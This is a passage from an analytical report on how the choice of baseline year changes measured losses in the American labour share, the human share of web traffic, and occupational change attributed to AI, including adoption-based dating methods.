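### Other reasons for the decline

Economists at the New York Fed list technological change, the rise of very large "superstar" firms and higher profit margins among the proposed causes of the long decline. GDN Online adds weaker unions and the move of manufacturing to lower-wage countries.

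Some of the decline comes from the tax code. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who point out that tax changes led many owners to reorganise their companies and take their income as profit. If a surgeon who owns a clinic switches from a salary to a share of the profits, she does the same work for the same money, but the labour share falls. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to such switches.

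Customs duties can also lower the workers' share. Suppose a company's output sells for $100, of which its workers get $54. If a new $2 duty raises the price to $102, the workers' share falls to 52.9%, even though the owners gain nothing. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes such taxes from output and finds no decline between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken still expects AI agents to lower the share eventually. The calculation ends just before the Bureau's uncorrected figure fell by another full point.

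Recessions also affect the share. According to New York Fed economists, before 2000 it usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later. They think the fall after the pandemic fits this pattern. They also find that the fall happened within industries, with little or no contribution from a shift towards industries with few workers. That isn't evidence against AI as a cause, because AI could just as well lower pay relative to output within each industry.

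Scheid (2026) credits AI with some of the recent rise in productivity. But Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the gains mostly predate the AI boom and come from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Some of that automation may be predictive machine learning, which a researcher who starts measuring in 2012 would count as AI.

### People's share of web traffic

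The security company Imperva estimates each year how much web traffic comes from bots, which are programs that load pages automatically. Its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) estimates that bots made up more than 53% of traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024, and people the other 47%.

Imperva has a commercial interest in a high number, because its parent company, Thales, advertises bot protection alongside the report. Other companies that see enough traffic to make an estimate tend to sell similar products, so a fully independent check is hard to find. One of them, Fastly, counted 49% in January 2026, according to AI CERTs. Each company also mainly sees traffic to its own customers' websites.

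Most bots, such as search-engine crawlers, programs that check competitors' prices, and scripts that try stolen passwords, have little to do with recent AI. Akamai, another security vendor, reports in *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) that AI bots made up only about 1% of bot traffic on its network, even after growing by 300% in a year. That figure probably misses ordinary-looking bots that attackers built with AI's help, a practice that ITPro's *AI is helping bad bots take over the internet* describes.

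Traffic is also a poor measure of human influence. Suppose an online shop gets 100 visits a day from people and 100 from a competitor's price checker. If the competitor starts checking three times as often, people's share of the traffic drops from 50% to 25%, even though the same customers still visit the shop and buy the same things.

The yearly reports began at Distil Networks, which Imperva bought in 2019. In these reports, bots made up about 42% of traffic in 2017, 37% in 2019 and 47% in 2022. Incapsula, another company that became part of Imperva, estimated 51% for 2012. That figure isn't comparable with the rest, because Incapsula's estimate for 2016 was 52% while Distil's was 39%.

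### The loss from each start date

The table subtracts the latest value of each series from its value at the start date. All figures are in percentage points.

| Start date | Labour share, Bureau of Labor Statistics, to 2024 | The same, extended to the third quarter of 2026 | Labour share, Penn World Table, to 2023 | People's share of web traffic, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61.3 − 58.3 = 3.0 | 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 59.1 − 56.8 = 2.3 | 49 − 47 = 2 (different method) |
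| 2017 | 61.5 − 58.3 = 3.2 | 3.2 + 1.5 = 4.7 | 59.1 − 56.8 = 2.3 | 58 − 47 = 11 |
| 2019 | 61.2 − 58.3 = 2.9 | 2.9 + 1.5 = 4.4 | 59.2 − 56.8 = 2.4 | 63 − 47 = 16 |
| 2022 | 58.9 − 58.3 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 | 57.6 − 56.8 = 0.8 | 53 − 47 = 6 |
| Average change in one year, up or down | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 3 |

The Bureau's annual series ends in 2024. The extension adds the fall since then in the Bureau's quarterly headline share, from an average of 54.5% in 2024 to 53.0%. This is approximate because the Bureau calculates the two series differently, and the annual one runs a few points higher. The extension adds the same 1.5 points to every row, so it doesn't change the differences between start dates.

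The measured loss in the labour share is almost the same whether a researcher starts in 2012, 2017 or 2019. In the Bureau's annual series, the three losses differ by at most 0.3 points, less than half of what the share moves in an average year. Starting in 2022 gives a loss 2.3 to 2.6 points smaller, a gap that ordinary variation does not easily explain.

The gap comes from the years 2020 to 2022. In the Bureau's series, the share fell by 1.6 points in 2021 alone. In the Penn World Table, it rose in 2020 and then fell by 3 points in two years. In both series, most of the drop came before ChatGPT's release, when few American firms used AI, and coincided with the recovery from the pandemic. Starting in 2019 instead of 2022 roughly doubles the measured loss by including a fall that AI is unlikely to have caused.

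For web traffic, the loss since 2019 is eight times the loss since 2012. Measured from 2014, between those two dates, people's share of traffic has *risen* by 6 points. Bots made up about 59% of traffic that year in Distil's figures, partly because harmless ones such as search crawlers were unusually active. ITPro reported that bots overtook people in 2024 "for the first time in a decade", which fits with bots having been ahead in 2014.

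### Quarters, revisions and trends

The choice of data can matter more than the choice between the first three start dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports the headline labour share as an index, which is 100 in 2017 and 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026. If 93.7 corresponds to a labour share of 53.0%, the share in 2017 was about 56.5%, and the loss since then is 3.5 points. The extended annual series gives a loss of 4.7 points.

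Starting from an average over a whole year, instead of the exact quarter of a milestone, avoids most of the quarterly noise. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the first quarter of 2019, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index stood at 101.3. Two quarters later it stood at 98.9. The loss up to 2026 is 4.3 points from the earlier quarter and 3.0 from the later one, though nothing about language models explains the difference. The labour share also jumped in the quarter after AlexNet's victory, rising from 56.5% to 58.1% in the last three months of 2012, according to figures the Bureau has since revised.

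The latest value is uncertain too. The Bureau first estimated the labour share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, and Roytburg reported 52.8% a few weeks later. After the annual revision of the national accounts in September, the index implies about 53.4%. This upward revision to the share is as large as the loss between 2022 and 2024 in the annual series.

Assuming that an earlier trend would have continued changes the results even more. The labour share fell by 6.4 points between 2000 and 2012. Extending that decline for another twelve years gives a prediction of 54.9% for 2024. The actual figure was 58.3%, so workers seem to have gained 3.4 points. Starting in 2019 and extending the trend of the previous seven years, when the share barely moved, gives a prediction of 61.1% for 2024 from the same series, and therefore a loss of 2.8 points.

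The right trend depends on why the share fell before 2012. If the cause was a one-off change, such as factories moving abroad, there was no reason to expect the fall to continue at the same speed. If the cause was a process that never stopped, such as the spread of very large firms, the flat years after 2012 need explaining.

### Which findings depend on the start date?

The American labour share is lower now than at any of the four start dates in the Bureau's series, and the Penn World Table shows the same up to 2023. The finding is secure for 2012, 2017 and 2019, where the loss is several times the change in an average year. For 2022, the loss up to 2024 was no larger than ordinary variation. It became clear only with the low figures of 2026, which Prakken's correction for customs duties does not cover and the Bureau may still revise.

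The labour share appears to have begun falling with ChatGPT only if the measurement starts in 2022. The fall after the pandemic was already under way by then, and a longer decline had begun around 2000. The Stanford economists' finding about young workers in jobs exposed to AI doesn't contradict this, because those workers earn too small a part of all wages to move the national share much.

A 2012 start date doesn't support the claim that deep learning lowered the labour share either. Between 2012 and 2019, while YouTube's recommender and neural translation spread, the share fell by 0.1 points in the Bureau's annual series and rose by 0.1 points in the Penn World Table. Predictive machine learning may have taken over many decisions in those years without a visible effect on the labour share.

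People's share of web traffic is lower now than at any of the four start dates, but the four comparisons agree partly by luck. The loss since 2012 is smaller than an average year's change and much smaller than the difference between the results of Incapsula's and Distil's methods. The comparisons with 2017, 2019 and 2022 are more reliable because they come from one series of reports. They support only the finding that bots' share of the traffic Imperva sees has grown since the late 2010s.

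### Politics and culture

Neither series covers politics or culture. Long political series exist, but they tend to measure something other than disempowerment. Turnout in American presidential elections, for example, rose from about 59% of eligible voters in 2012 to about 64% in 2024, but it would stay just as high if governments stopped acting on the results.

For culture, estimates of AI-written text in biomedical papers show nearly the same loss from all four start dates, because they treat text from before ChatGPT as human-written. An early start date therefore adds information about the economy, where statisticians were already recording the indicator in 2012, but it can't reveal a loss of cultural influence that nobody measured at the time.

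## Would it be better to date the start by actual use?

A famous release gives a precise start date, but it doesn't measure how much people were using AI by then. AlexNet and GPT-2 had few users in their first year, and ChatGPT had none when it was released. Economists who study older technologies have the same problem, and some date a technology by how widely it had spread instead. A researcher could do this for AI across the whole economy or separately for each firm or activity.

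### When one percent use it

Electricity has several plausible start dates. Thomas Edison invented a light bulb in 1879, and a large power station opened in New York in 1882. To get a more objective date, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start a technology's era when it reaches a 1% share in the median industry. For electricity, they measured the share of horsepower in manufacturing industries that came from electric motors, which gives a start date of 1894. For information technology, they measured computers and software as a share of each industry's capital, which gives 1971.

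Both years coincide with famous events, the start-up of the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls and Intel's invention of a microprocessor. But Jovanovic and Rousseau had to estimate 1894 by drawing a straight line between the figures for 1890 and 1900, and they don't insist that 1% is the right share. The match may be partly luck, or the events may have made 1% look like a sensible choice.

For AI in the broad sense, which includes predictive machine learning, the rule probably gives a start date of 2018 or earlier. The Census Bureau found that 3.2% of American firms used AI in 2016–18, though heavy users such as the information sector, at 9%, raised the average. In 2023–24, Bonney and colleagues found the lowest rates in construction and agriculture, at 1.4%, or roughly 30% of the national rate. If the ratio was similar in 2016–18, even those two sectors were close to 1% and the median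 sector was above it. The Bureau had no economy-wide figures on AI for earlier years, so the data don't show exactly when the median sector passed 1%.

For generative AI alone, the rule gives a start date of roughly 2023. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users about a year after its release. Worldwide use is a rough substitute for use in the median industry. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey of American workers that would suit the rule better, but the survey had no questions about generative AI until August 2024, presumably long after use had passed 1%.

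Counting firms also makes a technology look more widely used than counting horsepower does, because a firm that uses AI for one small task counts as much as a firm that uses it for everything. If all firms were the same size and those with AI gave it a tenth of their work, AI would do 1% of all work only when 10% of firms used it. The Census Bureau's survey first showed that level of use in late 2025.

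| What the researcher counts | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using any AI, in the median sector | 1% | Probably 2018 or earlier |
| People using ChatGPT each week, worldwide | 1% | About 2023 |
| All American firms using any AI | 5% | 2017 or early 2024, depending on the questionnaire |
| Work done by AI, under the assumptions above | 1% | Late 2025 |

The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to start near the transformer or near ChatGPT. People can still get the earlier date by defining AI broadly, or the later one by defining it narrowly or raising the threshold.

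The year a technology reaches 1% use works better as a baseline than as the date its effects are assumed to begin. American productivity growth picked up only after 1915, two decades after electricity passed the 1% threshold, when factories had begun to fit separate motors to their machines. If AI follows a similar course, a baseline from the year of 1% use would include little of AI's effect, but an event study around that year would find almost nothing.

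### Comparing AI with computers and the internet

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, keeps November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, as its start date. It compares how much the mix of occupations changed after that date with how much it changed over the same number of months after computers and the internet arrived. Notebookcheck's *New study finds AI has little influence on jobs* gives the comparison periods as 1984–89 for computers and 1996–2002 for the internet, with 2016–19 as a control.

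The measure is a dissimilarity index. In its standard form it is

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(b)|

where sᵢ(b) is the share of workers in occupation i at the start date and sᵢ(t) is the share at the later date. Here is an economy with only three occupations.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share 33 months later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 44% | 6 |
| Drivers | 30% | 31% | 1 |
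| Nurses | 20% | 25% | 5 |

The differences add up to 12. The formula halves this to 6 because every point that one occupation loses is a point that another gains. At least 6% of workers would therefore have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

ITPro's *AI isn't taking anyone's jobs, finds Yale study* reports that in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the American job mix changed by less than one percentage point more than in the earlier periods. The change was largest in the information sector, at almost 14%. But the Budget Lab's researchers found that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release, both in that sector and across the economy. They also checked whether unemployed people increasingly came from exposed occupations. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that language models could help with roughly 25–35% of the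 tasks in these people's former jobs, however long they had been out of work. Rogelberg's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab still found broad stability in early 2026.

These results are good evidence against an upheaval across the whole labour market but, as the researchers stress, much weaker evidence about particular occupations. If an occupation that employs one worker in 500 vanished, the index would rise by only 0.2 points.

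The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. The Budget Lab starts counting in 1984 for computers, but by Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule the computer era began in 1971, so computers had already been spreading for 13 years. For ChatGPT, it starts counting on the day of release. The two technologies were therefore at quite different stages 33 months after their start dates.

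The periods also differ in how fast jobs were changing for other reasons. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, tracked occupations back to 1880 and found that 1990–2017 was the calmest stretch since then. That stretch includes the whole internet period and the first half of the control period. Occupations have shifted very rapidly since the pandemic, and they can't yet tell whether this is a temporary effect of it or an early sign of AI. "Slightly faster than during the internet boom" therefore means slightly faster than in an unusually quiet time. The mix of occupations changed much more between 1940 and 1970, when farm jobs were disappearing and office jobs were multiplying.

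Starting the index during a slump can make a recovery look like disruption. If waiters are 5% of workers in 2019, 3% in 2020 and 5% again in 2022, their return counts as change in an index that starts in 2020 but adds nothing to one that starts in 2019. A simple check would be to calculate the index from every possible start month and see whether November 2022 stands out.

Starting the measurement at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also makes any earlier effect of AI part of the baseline. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of about a quarter over a decade that was mostly before ChatGPT. Deming and colleagues suspect that predictive AI contributed, because online shops used it to set prices, recommend products and manage stock.

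### A separate date for each adopter

AI reached different activities in different years. YouTube was using deep learning for its recommendations by 2016, programmers got GitHub Copilot in 2021 and 2022, and biomedical researchers seem to have begun writing with AI only after ChatGPT came out. So a researcher can give each activity or firm its own start date and measure change from then.

Economists call this staggered adoption. In the invented example below, the indicator is the percentage of loan applications that a bank's staff decide themselves.

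| Bank | Adopts AI | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 80 | 75 | 55 |
| C | Not yet | 80 | 75 | 70 |

As in any event study, the effect is an adopting bank's loss since its last measurement before it adopted AI, minus the loss over the same years at banks that still have no AI.

Bank A lost 20 points between 2019 and 2022, while B and C lost 5 each, so the effect on A by 2022 is 15 points. Bank B lost 20 points between 2022 and 2025, while C lost 5, so the effect on B is also 15 points. A common start date of 2022 would leave out the 15 points that A had already lost to AI, because A's baseline would be its score after that loss.

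The choice of comparison bank matters just as much. Between 2022 and 2025, A was still losing decisions to the system it had adopted in 2020. A and B both lost 20 points in that period, so comparing B with A would wrongly suggest that AI had no effect on B. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that economists' usual regression for such data included comparisons of this kind. Newer methods, such as one that Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published the same year, can limit the comparison to firms that have not adopted yet.

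To use these methods, a researcher needs to know when each firm adopted AI, the values of its indicator in the years before, and which firms still had no AI. Such data are scarce. In its current survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI now, not when they started. It contacts the same firm only every 12 weeks, and few firms respond. The firms without AI also become fewer and less typical every year.

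Data on use often come too late to date adoption. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts occupations by whether people use Claude mainly to automate tasks or to help with them, but the classification relies on conversations from March 2025 reports, and much of the change in employment that the paper studies had happened by then. The classification can't show who adopted AI first, and some people may have turned to Claude because their employer had stopped hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) measures both adoption and exposure, but compares all groups before and after the same date, the arrival of large language models.

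An occupation rarely has a single adoption date. Bick and colleagues found that American workers use generative AI in many occupations, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Adoption isn't always permanent either, though the simplest methods assume that a firm that adopts AI keeps using it. Bonney and colleagues report that in the winter of 2023–24, 14.5% of the firms using AI did not expect to be using it six months later, and another 17.6% did not know.

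Even if we knew exactly when each firm started using AI, adopters may have differed from other firms before then. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI were larger, tended to be younger, performed better and were more often hiring. Suppose an adopter was growing by 5% a year and other firms by 1%. If AI reduces the adopter's growth to 3%, it still grows faster than the others, and someone who simply compares them would conclude that AI raised growth by 2 points when it actually reduced it by 2 points.

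Comparing early adopters with later ones helps, because they resemble each other more than they resemble firms with no plans to adopt. Firms with AI had 34 employees on average and those planning to adopt it within six months had 36, compared with 18 for firms with no AI and no plans for it. A researcher can also check whether early and later adopters were already on different trends before the early ones adopted AI.

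Neither remedy works if firms' circumstances determine when they adopt AI. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that a recession could push many companies to adopt it. If they cut staff in the same year because sales had collapsed, the date of adoption would coincide with job losses that AI didn't cause.

Staggered adoption has already helped researchers study AI's effect on jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that, in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that adopted chatbots did not create or destroy jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. Staggered adoption is harder to use for human influence because the people who lose influence are often not the ones who adopt AI. A loan applicant has no adoption date, but can lose the chance to explain an unusual income to a person when the bank adopts AI. In that case, the indicator has to use the bank's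 adoption date and cover its customers as well as its staff.

### Several start dates side by side

A researcher who can't justify a single start date can report results from several, as in the comparison of the labour share from all four milestones. This needs no data on adoption. It also makes a convenient choice harder to hide, because readers can see the results from the other dates.

Comparing several start dates tests the choice of baseline, but every row in the table uses the same final value, so agreement between the rows can't reveal an error in that value. If the statistics office later raises the 2026 labour share by half a point, every loss will shrink by half a point.

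More start dates also mean more chances of a striking result. If four independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

Comparisons that share most of their data are not independent, so the real figure is lower but still above 5%. A newspaper, or a company with something to sell, can report only the most dramatic row.

The rows should differ only in their start date. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* includes one estimate in yearly steps and another in half-yearly steps. According to the paper, step length alone does not explain the difference between the two estimates, because the base period, end point and weights also change.

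Some years are best avoided as base periods. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since extended with data to June 2026, follows American occupations from 2017 and dates the generative AI era from the first quarter of 2023. Its main analyses don't use 2020 or 2021 as base periods.

### The case for milestones

| Way of dating | Clarity | Room for hand-picking | Comparison across domains | Data needed |
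|---|---|---|---|---|
| One milestone | A day anyone can look up | Which milestone | Same date everywhere, though AI arrived at different times | The indicator |
| Share of use | Takes some explaining | Definition of AI, unit and percentage | Only with similar adoption data for each domain | Adoption surveys from before the threshold |
| Clocks for several technologies | Easy to show on a graph | Start of each earlier era | Compares technologies, not domains | The indicator for every era |
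| Each adopter's own date | Many dates to explain | What counts as adoption | By years since adoption | Adoption dates and earlier history |
| Several milestones | Several answers | Which answer to stress | Same dates everywhere | The indicator back to the earliest date |

Milestones do well on clarity and data because they are public and easy to check. The date 30 November 2022 doesn't depend on how a survey is worded, whereas the Census Bureau's new wording in 2025 sharply raised its estimate of AI use. A milestone is also fixed before a researcher looks at the indicator. Frank and colleagues' program instead located breaks using the unemployment claims themselves, so those breaks aren't independent evidence of when AI arrived.

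Economists can still hand-pick a milestone, starting in 2019 to show a large loss in the labour share or in 2022 to show a small one. Jovanovic and Rousseau looked for a rule partly because electricity had the same problem, with 15 years between Edison's bulb and Niagara Falls. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their start date, and the reason for it, before they calculate any losses. They could do the same with a 1% threshold, but they would also have to fix the definition of AI and the survey in advance, and hope that the survey question doesn't change.
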